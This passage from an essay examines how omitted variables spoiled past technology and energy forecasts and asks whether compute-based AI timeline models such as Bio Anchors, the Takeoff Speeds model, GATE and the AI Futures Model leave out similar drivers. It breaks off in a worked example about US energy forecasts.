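# Omitted variables in failed technology forecasts, and whether compute-based AI forecasts omit them too

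## What an omitted variable is, and when omitting one spoils a forecast

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, or how widely people will use it at a stated date. Manufacturers use forecasts to choose which products to develop, and hospitals use them to decide whether to buy equipment now or wait for the next generation. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it refers to. Most commercial forecasts look one to five years ahead. Armies often need to look further ahead because a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first use (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*).

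Many long-range forecasts of energy, computing and transport went wrong because the forecaster left out something that later mattered, or treated it as a constant. The same could happen to compute-based forecasts of artificial intelligence, which predict when AI will reach certain capabilities by comparing the computation available for training AI systems with the computation that the forecasters think those capabilities need. Several later models build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which uses biological quantities, such as the brain's computing capacity, to estimate how much computation is needed. To check whether such forecasts omit the things that spoiled older ones, we first need to define an omission, which is a little difficult.

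### Omitted variables and wrong values

A forecast is a claim about the value of some quantity at a future date. A model is the rule that produces the claim. It may be a system of equations, a spreadsheet, or a straight line drawn through the points on a graph. A model's variables are the quantities in it that can change over time, and its parameters are the numbers that specify how the variables are related.

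Suppose someone wants to forecast how much petrol a country's cars will burn in twenty years. A simple model multiplies the number of cars by the distance each travels and by the fuel it uses per kilometre. The number of cars is a variable. If the forecaster makes it grow with income, the number of extra cars per extra unit of income is a parameter.

This forecast can miss because the forecaster expected 30 million cars and there are 40 million. That error is a wrong value for a quantity the model contains. The forecast can also miss because the forecaster kept fuel use per kilometre at today's figure for all twenty years, and engines improved. Fuel use is then an omitted variable, which is a quantity that affects the outcome but is missing from the model, or that the model holds constant although it can change. Fuel use has its own row in the spreadsheet, but it still counts as omitted because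 its value is fixed. The price of petrol has no row at all, and leaving it out would have caused little error until something like the 1973 oil embargo changed the price.

The borderline case, and the one that comes up most in technology, is a constant growth rate. The simplest trend forecast is

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 + g)^t

where Y(0) is today's level, g the yearly growth rate and t the number of years. Say that g has been 40 percent for as long as anyone has measured it, and that after the forecast it drops to 20 percent. Over ten years the forecaster expects a 29-fold increase and gets a 6-fold one. Is that a wrong value for g? In a bookkeeping sense, yes. But the forecaster measured g correctly. It changed because something behind it changed, perhaps research budgets or the price of a material, and none of that was in the model. A growth rate held constant omits whatever drives the growth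 rate.

Checking the data available when the forecast was made is a rough but reasonably good way to tell the cases apart. If a more careful reading would have given 20 percent, the forecaster had a wrong value. If the data really did show 40 percent and growth slowed afterwards, the forecaster omitted a variable. The forecasting firm TFI similarly warns that trend extrapolation tends to miss changes in the forces driving a trend. Its example is the e-commerce boom of the 1990s, which reversed when the expected profits did not arrive.

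### Hendry and Mizon's result

Every model omits nearly all variables, so omission alone can't be what spoils a forecast. The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon worked out when it does in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (2011). They treat systems with many variables, but one variable is enough to show the idea.

Let y be the quantity to forecast and z something that affects it:

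y = a + G × z + e

Here a is a constant, G is the amount by which y changes when z rises by one unit, and e is noise that averages zero. In the past z has fluctuated around a mean m. A forecaster who has never heard of z looks at the record of y, finds that it fluctuates around a + G × m, and forecasts that number. Now let the mean of z move to m*. The average of y becomes a + G × m*, and the forecast is off, on average, by

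(a + G × m*) − (a + G × m) = G × (m* − m)

So the error from leaving z out is its coefficient times the shift in its mean. If the mean doesn't change, leaving z out adds no average error, however strongly z affects y. Hendry and Mizon call a change in a variable's average level after the forecast is made a "location shift".

Suppose y = 2 + 0.5z. While z averages 4, y also averages 4, so a forecast of 4 every year is right on average. If z then rises to 10, y is 7 and the forecast is 3 too low, which is 0.5 times the rise of 6 in z.

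The forecast of 4 is right on average, but it can still miss in any given case. If z swings between 2 and 6, y swings between 3 and 5, and the forecast misses by up to 1 in either direction. A forecaster who could predict z would avoid those misses. *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models* (Hendry and Mizon, 2012) lists this effect in a table of error sources, where the omitted variable adds to the variance of the error but does not change its average.

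Over long horizons, the error from an omitted variable can build up gradually, so the omission may look minor at first. Suppose half of last year's y carries over into this year's, as it might with a stock of machines that wears out slowly. A forecast made just before z jumps by 6 is then 3 too low in the first year, 4.5 in the second and 5.25 in the third, and the error approaches 6. Errors from several omitted variables can also cancel out. If the model leaves out another quantity that lowers y by 1 for each unit, and that quantity rises by 3 just as z jumps, the forecast of 4 comes out right even though the model omits both variables.

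Including z helps only if one can forecast z tolerably well. Even then, a model with the right variables can forecast badly. In the 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon generated an artificial series in which each value kept 0.8 of the previous one, then cut that figure to 0.4 for five periods. When the series had a long-run mean of zero, the cut hardly disturbed the forecasts, with or without z in the model. When it had a long-run mean of 50, the same cut lowered the mean to 17 and the forecasts failed badly, although the model contained every relevant variable. In a last run, they left z out, made the same cut, and also raised the constant from 10 to 50. The forecasts were fine even though almost everything about the model was now wrong, because the changes offset each other and left the long-run mean of the series where it was.

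Different combinations of changes can shift the mean by the same amount, so the size of a miss doesn't reveal what caused it. In their fullest breakdown, Hendry and Mizon split a single forecast error into nineteen terms, but we observe only their sum. To blame a failed forecast on an omitted variable, one has to show separately that the variable changed and that it had enough influence to matter.

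### Why a trend can hold for decades and then fail

As long as the mean of z stays constant, a model that omits z passes every check against past data. More years of such data make people more confident in the model, but provide no information about what happens when that mean changes. We therefore can't tell from past data alone whether omitting z will harm later forecasts.

British economic output is an example from outside technology. By early 2007 it had grown for sixteen years without interruption, and that February the Bank of England's central projection was for steady growth to continue to the end of 2009. A year later the Bank expected a slowdown. Output then fell at an annual rate of 9 percent. Hendry and Mizon fitted a simple model to data from 1989 to 2007. It passed the standard statistical tests on those years but failed from 2008 on.

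This result may not carry over to technology, because its derivation rests on assumptions that a growing technology may well violate. One is that the system is linear, meaning that a unit of z has the same effect on y at every level. Another is that the system is stationary over the period used to build the model, which means, roughly, that its variables fluctuate around fixed averages with a fixed spread, whereas computing power and solar capacity keep growing.

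Hendry and Mizon's standard repair for series that trend is to work with yearly changes instead of levels. For a technology that grows by a percentage each year, this means treating the growth rate as y. The result then holds for the growth rate, and it becomes more worrying, because after a one-off shift in something the model omits, each year's error compounds the error already in the level. In the example above, a drop in growth from 40 to 20 percent leaves the forecast nearly 5 times too high after ten years and about 22 times too high after twenty.

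The repair works only if the growth rate has a stable average. If getting larger makes an industry grow faster, its growth rate may have no stable average to shift from.

Failures of linearity are less visible, and they make the theorem less reassuring because omitting a variable can then spoil a forecast even when the variable's mean stays the same. Suppose y = z². If z alternates between 3 and 5, its mean is 4 and y averages 17. If z then starts alternating between 0 and 8, its mean is still 4, but y averages 32. So for technology, the result is more useful for identifying which influential quantities have moved or could move than for calculating the size of the miss.

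### The record of long-range forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of one to five and six to ten years, and 14 percent at eleven years or more. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the window widens with the horizon, to six years on either side for a twenty-year forecast.

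That 14 percent is not a firm estimate. Carie Mullins, one of the study's authors, later applied the same scoring rule to forecasts of ten years or more from sixteen documents, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. In Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, the success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty and 36 percent beyond twenty, so accuracy did not fall with distance among these long-range forecasts. The technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37 percent. Since the scoring rule was the same, the choice of documents seems to account for much of the difference from the earlier 14 percent.

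The rule also has odd effects. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the follow-up, describes one in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close. The forecast still counted as a failure because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985, just outside the window.

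Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late. If the variables forecasters omit mostly slowed technology down, forecasts would tend to be too early, and one could correct for this by adding a few years to every date. Since the errors don't favor either direction, one has to ask what each forecast omits and whether including it would make the predicted date earlier or later.

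*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge all hundred. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so a forecast that came true in 2010 would be a miss.

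About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, though Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than about 50 percent in every other field. Business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, while human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

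Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, already visible in 1967. This fits the omission result. A forecaster who extended those trends left out nearly everything that drove them, but the forecast still succeeded because the drivers kept up their pace for another thirty-three years. This is an interpretation, because Albright did not measure the drivers, and nobody in 1967 could have known which trends would last.

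The split between fields does recur. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and asked ten experts to grade their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for technologies with mainly physical effects. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious".

Kott and Perconti's overall average is far above 14 percent, and part of the reason must be how they scored forecasts. A forecast counted as entirely true if by 2020 anyone, anywhere, had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into even experimental use. It still counted if the technology arrived early or was never widely adopted. They chose this rule to separate the technology from politics and military need, which is sensible for judging engineers' foresight. But the rule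 also excludes from the score many of the errors caused by omitting variables such as price, demand and law. For example, omitting price or law could spoil a forecast that most people will ride in driverless cars without spoiling a forecast that such cars will exist.

None of these studies separates failures caused by omitted variables from those caused by wrong values, and they could hardly have done so. Open Philanthropy concludes that past forecasting exercises teach little about what makes a forecast accurate, because so many of the forecasts are vague, few state probabilities, and there is usually no simple baseline for comparison. The success rates show that long-range forecasts often fail and that forecasts about computing have failed less often. Finding the causes requires examining individual cases to see what each model included.

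### Absent, fixed and responsive

A model can treat a variable in one of three ways. The variable is absent if it is not in the model. It is fixed if it is in the model but follows a path that the forecaster set in advance. It is responsive if other quantities in the model determine it. Hendry and Mizon use a similar division between variables that a model omits, variables that forecasters project "off-line" and then feed in, and variables that the model explains. Their examples of off-line inputs include commodity prices and exchange rates.

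The earlier example, y = 2 + 0.5z, shows what difference the verdict makes. Suppose that z depends on a price p, with z = 1 + 3p. The price has always been 1, so z has always been 4. Then the price rises to 3, and z rises to 10.

| Treatment of z in the model | Forecast of y | Error (true value 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 4 | 3 too low |
| Fixed, held constant at 4 | 4 | 3 too low |
| Fixed, on a preset path that reaches 8 | 6 | 1 too low |
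| Responsive to p, with p forecast correctly | 7 | None |

Holding z constant makes the forecast exactly as wrong as leaving it out, so the definition of an omitted variable covers both. The model with the preset path to 8 lets z change but gives it the wrong value, so this error doesn't count as an omitted variable. The path also doesn't respond to the price, so the model would still forecast a y of 6 if the price were 5.

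A model can let a variable respond to others and still give it the wrong value. While the price stayed at 1, the rule z = 2 + 2p fitted the record as well as the true rule did, and a forecaster who believed it would also have arrived at 6. Making z depend on p also means that p needs a forecast, and p has causes of its own. Every model has to take some quantities as given or leave them out, so calling a quantity "fixed" or even "absent" is a criticism only if it has a large effect on the outcome and its average has moved or could plausibly move within the forecast horizon.

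Spending on the computation that trains AI systems can be absent, fixed or responsive, depending on the forecast. It is absent from a forecast that only extends a line through past test scores. It is fixed in a model where the forecaster sets a budget for each future year. It is responsive in a model where the revenue from one generation of AI systems determines what developers spend on the next.

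## How compute-based AI forecasts turn inputs into dates

Developers train an AI system by running a huge number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust the numbers inside the system until it does its task well. Each operation is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The date in a compute-based forecast is the first year developers can afford the number of FLOP that the forecaster thinks a given ability needs.

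When Bio Anchors appeared, developers could not come close to affording the training it considers. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Bio Anchors for general readers, estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. The forecast date therefore depends on how fast three things change: developers' spending on a training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the training methods.

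### Effective compute

The first two multiply to give the physical computation in a training run:

physical compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

A developer who spends $100 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar gets 10^25 FLOP. If the budget then doubles and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the developer gets 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. To include it, forecasters count each physical FLOP as worth more than one FLOP from a chosen base year:

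effective compute = physical compute × software

Here "software" is a number that starts at 1 in the base year. If better methods reach the old performance with half the FLOP, software rises to 2, and the 3 × 10^25 physical FLOP equal 6 × 10^25 effective FLOP. As an illustration, Davidson (2023) writes in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

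Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(software)

Growth measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, adds across inputs. In the example, spending grew by 0.30 orders of magnitude, FLOP per dollar by 0.18 and software by 0.30. The total is 0.78 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of six.

The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the requirement, R. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* works this way too, though Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, does not derive its requirement from biology. Nobody knows R, so the forecaster gives it a probability distribution:

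P(trainable by year t) = P(R ≤ effective compute in year t)

If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough, and expects effective compute to reach 10^30 FLOP in 2040, the forecast is 30 percent by 2040. The comparison is the same if the forecaster divides the requirement by gains in software efficiency instead of multiplying the supply by them. Bio Anchors divides the requirement, and its rate of algorithmic progress varies across hypotheses about R.

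These forecasts treat better methods as a way to get more out of the same amount of computation. They leave out discoveries that would allow something no amount of computation could have achieved with the old methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, measuring progress in effective FLOP has held up since 2020, although effective compute has grown faster than Bio Anchors projected.

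### The six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), known as Bio Anchors, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to something like 30 percent. Cotra estimates how many FLOP training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods, if researchers had two to five years to work out the design. She considers six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity.

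Three of them, the neural network hypotheses, treat the model as a larger version of existing networks. They share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D, where D = K × P^α

F is the computation the model does to process what a person would take in during one second, called a "subjective second". At human reading speed, a subjective second of text is about three tokens, or word fragments. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much subjective time passes before the model gets a useful signal of how well it did. D is the number of training examples of length H. It depends on P, the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and on two constants, K and α, that come from experience with existing networks.

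Cotra puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and sets F ten times higher, at 10^16, to allow for AI designs being less efficient than the brain. She estimates P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, from the fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters increases the number of examples by about 74 percent.

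H is much harder to estimate. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and finds everything from one second to several years plausible. A model that learns to write by predicting the next token gets feedback on each prediction almost immediately. If transformative work requires learning new skills over months, as people do, one training example might have to last for months. There may be shortcuts, such as human feedback on the early steps of a long task, or skills that transfer from short tasks to long ones.

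She therefore splits the range into three hypotheses, with median horizons of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. Their median requirements are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. The horizon, H, accounts for most of this spread, because the total is proportional to H and a year is about a million times longer than 32 seconds.

The Genome Anchor uses the same formula with horizons of one to 32 years, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Its rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra is sceptical because, by the same logic, a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain could have been trained to pick up new video games for a little over $2 million, and nobody had managed this despite various attempts.

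For the other two anchors, Cotra estimates total FLOP directly, without the formula. For the Lifetime Anchor, she multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplies this by 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

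The Evolution Anchor estimates the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that 10^21 creatures are alive at any time and that each one's nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode worm's. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra also adjusts for the fact that no company has yet trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size or somewhat larger could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. So Cotra rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30 percent of the Lifetime Anchor's distribution and moves its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removes about 10 percent of the Short Horizon distribution and hardly affects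 the others.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short Horizon Neural Network | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome Anchor | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
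| Medium Horizon Neural Network | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long Horizon Neural Network | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution Anchor | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the Evolution Anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She starts with the hypotheses that require the most compute, giving a 90 percent chance that the Evolution Anchor's amount or less would be enough and an 80 percent chance that the Long Horizon amount or less would. She can see how someone might put the second figure closer to a third. She considers Medium Horizon the most likely single hypothesis because the possible shortcuts seem more likely to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days than to seconds. In the model, transformative AI doesn't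 arrive this century if no hypothesis holds.

The three hypotheses that require the least compute together have 35 percent of the weight, and Medium Horizon brings the total to 65 percent. The median of the combined distribution is therefore around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, about eleven orders of magnitude more than AlphaStar's training run used.

### The paths in Bio Anchors and the resulting dates

Bio Anchors assumes a path over time for each of the other inputs. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10^24. Spending on the most expensive training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the leading economy's GDP, after which it grows with GDP at 3 percent a year.

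Algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 3.5 years for the Lifetime Anchor and every three years for the Short Horizon and Genome hypotheses. In total, it can reduce the Lifetime and Short Horizon requirements by a factor of at most about 100, and the Genome requirement by at most about 1,000.

These numbers are enough to work out a date by hand. The Short Horizon hypothesis has a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP in 2020. If spending doubles every two years, the largest budget grows about 45-fold between 2025 and 2036, to $45 billion, and a dollar buys about 21 times as much computation. The 2036 budget therefore buys about 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP. By then, sixteen years of algorithmic progress have lowered the requirement about 40-fold, to 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The budget would have fallen short a year earlier, so the median date for this hypothesis is 2036.

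This also gives a rough check on the full model. By 2036, about half of the Short Horizon hypothesis's 20 percent and most of the Lifetime Anchor's 5 percent are within reach, for a total of a little under 15 percent. The lower ends of the other distributions add some probability. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the model's original results as roughly a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

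Other accounts give slightly different dates. Karnofsky gives a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2055, while Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 10 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. Both put the chance by 2100 at about 80 percent. These differences are small compared with the range of dates the forecast covers. When Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its estimates as "very much in flux".

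Bio Anchors has no separate variable for training data or for the number of researchers. A comment under the *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that someone who considers data the bottleneck can still use the model by raising the 2020 requirement and replacing the algorithmic trend with a trend in data gathering. The arithmetic works, but the user has to get the data trend from elsewhere.

### Task automation in the Takeoff Speeds model

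In Bio Anchors, the forecast date is when one very capable model becomes affordable. Weaker AI systems don't affect hardware or software progress, because the forecaster sets those trends in advance. In the Takeoff Speeds model, weaker systems automate some work, including some of the research that leads to stronger systems.

Davidson divides the economy's cognitive work into tasks and weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He then estimates how long the move from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of this work to AI that could readily automate all of it will take. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable for organisations and that they could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Even 20 percent is a large share economically, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour, which makes a fifth of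 that labour worth about $10 trillion a year.

The distance between the two points is a ratio of effective compute:

effective FLOP gap = requirement for 100% of tasks ÷ requirement for 20% of tasks

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considers about one to eight plausible. In a simple version without AI automation, effective compute in the largest training run first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth slows to 0.4 once the largest run uses so much of the world's AI chips that its share can't keep rising. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing the gap takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

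The full model replaces this constant speed with a simulation. For hardware and software it uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on research effort but gets harder as it goes on. One simple equation of this kind is

g(software) = c × research effort × software^(−b)

where b is above zero and measures how quickly progress gets harder. If research effort stays the same, growth slows down, because software is rising and pulls the last term towards zero. Growth can continue at the same rate only if research effort keeps increasing. Human research effort increases as investment rises, and AI adds to it by automating research tasks.

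Automating some of the tasks doesn't multiply output by the same amount, because the remaining tasks still take time. The model represents this with a constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important tasks it looks like this:

output = (½ × x1^ρ + ½ × x2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x1 and x2 are the amounts of each task done, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace the other. Suppose ρ is −1, so that the tasks replace each other poorly, and both amounts start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If AI raises x1 to 100, output rises only to about 1.98, because people still do the second task at the old pace. Once AI does the second task as well, this limit goes away, so such a model can show growth speeding up sharply as AI takes over the last tasks.

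With Davidson's best-guess inputs and no AI automation, the full model gives about 12 years to cross the gap, because it includes bottlenecks that the simple version leaves out. With automation, it gives about 5 years. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median fell to about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and another tenth over 12.5. Part of the drop comes from runs in which full automation needs relatively little computation, so the gap can't be large because it has to fit between today's systems and that requirement. Another part comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

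The Takeoff Speeds model takes its requirement distribution for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, from Bio Anchors. Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he attributes to Bio Anchors. The difference comes from a higher ceiling on spending, faster research due to partial automation, and the possibility that developers with a great deal of computation for running AI systems could automate everything sooner. His model still leaves out data and the delays between developing AI and deploying it.

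### Investment choices in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model that also links computation to automation and automation to growth. Its main addition is that it calculates investment from its expected returns. In Bio Anchors, the forecaster sets the largest budget for each year, and in the Takeoff Speeds model, the forecaster chooses how fast human investment rises.

The model has three linked parts. In the first, investment in chips, factories, data centres and research produces effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automation. More computation for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more computation for running the trained systems increases the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks. The third part calculates what the economy produces:

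output = F(labour, capital, fixed resources)

Labour here includes both people and AI, and fixed resources, such as land, can't be accumulated. Leaving aside the extra cost of expanding quickly, the economy divides its output among three uses:

output = consumption + investment in AI + other investment

A single imaginary planner makes this division for the whole economy, choosing it to maximise the present value of consumption, C0 + C1/(1 + r) + C2/(1 + r)^2 + …, where C0 is consumption now, C1 is consumption next year, and r is the yearly rate at which future consumption is discounted. If r is 5 percent, the planner will give up a dollar of consumption today to buy chips when doing so adds more than $1.63 of consumption ten years later.

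A change in one input can affect the timing of automation both directly and through investment. If the user raises the computation needed for full automation, the economy takes longer to reach it, and the planner may also invest less because the returns come later. By contrast, automation raises output, which gives the planner more money for AI and more reason to spend it there.

Epoch AI chose a planner, an odd stand-in for competing companies, to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows in advance how much automation any amount of effective compute will bring. Two optional additions relax these assumptions. One gives the planner uncertain beliefs that change as results come in. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to the rest of society, so that investment in AI falls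 below the ideal level.

Like the Takeoff Speeds model, GATE leaves out data. It also leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI. Epoch AI also warns that effective compute uses one number for software, which can't show how the value of a new method varies with the scale of computation. A method that halves the FLOP needed for a small training run may save more or less than half in a huge one.

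### Time horizons in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its model in December 2025. By then AI systems could do much real software work, so the forecasters could measure the systems' progress and rely less on comparisons with the brain. Their main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

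Effective compute remains the main driver. The model uses the past trend to relate it to the time horizon, and the forecaster chooses a horizon at which AI could do all the coding in an AI company. If the current horizon is 4 hours and the forecaster chooses 128 hours, the horizon has to double five times. At six months per doubling, that takes 30 months. The forecaster can also assume that each doubling is easier than the one before, on the grounds that someone who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills needed for a two-month one. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all five take just under 25 months.

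These sums leave out the effect of AI on research. In the model, coding work and computation combine to determine how many experiments an AI company can run, and the value of the experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing which ones to run:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort then drives software progress, which raises effective compute. AI first contributes by writing code and later by improving research taste. Computation for experiments stays scarce even when coding takes almost no effort, which limits how much automated coding can speed up research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s.

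In 2026 the forecasters added two more anchors, one based on how much AI measurably speeds up research and one based on revenue. For each, much as with the time horizon, the forecaster estimates the level it would reach when AI hits the milestone, compares that with the current level, and projects the growth between them. A measured research speed-up is close to what the model is meant to predict, whereas a time horizon on test tasks needs a further assumption about how test results carry over to real work. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices and competition.

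### What each date refers to

Bio Anchors estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* suggests that building the model and putting it to use could take up to about four years more. The Takeoff Speeds model has one milestone for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and another for having enough computation to run it in place of all the people doing them. Even at the second milestone, organisations could readily replace those people but might not. GATE also models the economic effect, calculating output and consumption year by year. The coding milestone in the AI Futures Model is much narrower, since an AI could do all of an AI company's programming while people still chose the experiments and did most of the work elsewhere in the economy.

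| Model | Main inputs | What the output means | Headline date at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Six hypotheses about the requirement; set paths for spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress | Capability: a transformative model is affordable to train | Median about 2050 |
| Takeoff Speeds model (2023) | Bio Anchors requirement; effective FLOP gap; growth of investment; returns to research; substitution between tasks | Capability and potential automation: AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 for AGI; about 3 years from 20% to 100% automation |
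| GATE (2025) | Computation needed for full automation; returns to research; costs of fast expansion; value placed on future consumption | Economic effect: paths of automation, output and investment | Depends on the user's settings |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time-horizon trend; computation; coding labour; research taste | Automation within AI companies: AI can do all the coding | Early 2030s |

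The 2043 and 2053 medians are fairly comparable, because Davidson used the same requirement distribution for both. The early-2030s date is not comparable with either. Someone could consistently expect automated coding in 2032 and a transformed economy in 2050, if the remaining research tasks turned out to be hard or companies adopted AI slowly.

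## Efficiency gains when energy or computing becomes costly

When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises and people economise. When fuel is scarce, for example, they drive less at first, then buy a more efficient car when the old one wears out. If the price stays high, engineers design better engines and governments set efficiency standards. These responses lower demand, which partly offsets the price rise. Systems analysts call this loop a balancing feedback because the effects of a change work against the change.

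Some responses to high energy prices last longer than others. Someone who stays at home while petrol is expensive will drive again when it gets cheap, but a better engine design doesn't go away when the price falls. A model that relates energy use only to today's price will therefore miss savings that began under an earlier, higher price.

### US energy use in 2000

*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules of primary energy. (An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and primary energy includes the fuel energy that power stations lose as heat.) Nearly all of the dozens of 1970s forecasts in a Department of Energy review were too high.

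Dupree and West made the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, projecting that American energy use would reach 201 exajoules in 2000. Energy use had risen in step with GDP for decades, and they expected it to keep growing at 3.6 percent a year, which implies a starting level of about 75 exajoules in 1972. Actual use in 2000 was 103 exajoules, so growth from that level averaged only about 1.2 percent a year.

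In 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Businesses, households and governments began to take efficiency seriously, and energy use stopped tracking GDP. By 1975 Dupree had lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules to allow for higher prices and new government policies, but this removed only 29 of the 98 exajoules of excess.

In a 1979 forecast, Hudson and Jorgenson assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both prices were about right, but their projection of 168 exajoules of energy use was still more than 60 percent too high. This makes wrong prices a less convincing explanation for Dupree's error.

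Craig and colleagues describe a test that Alan Sanstad and two co-authors ran on forecasts of this type. Sanstad's group found that the models would produce the true consumption in 2000 only if prices were several times higher than the real ones. They concluded that the models failed because they could not represent endogenous technological change, meaning technology that improves in response to economic conditions.

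Some made-up numbers show why the required prices are so high. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in price lowers energy use by 0.3 percent, and that technology stays the same. To bring 168 exajoules down to 103, the price would have to be about five times higher:

168 × 5.1^(−0.3) ≈ 103

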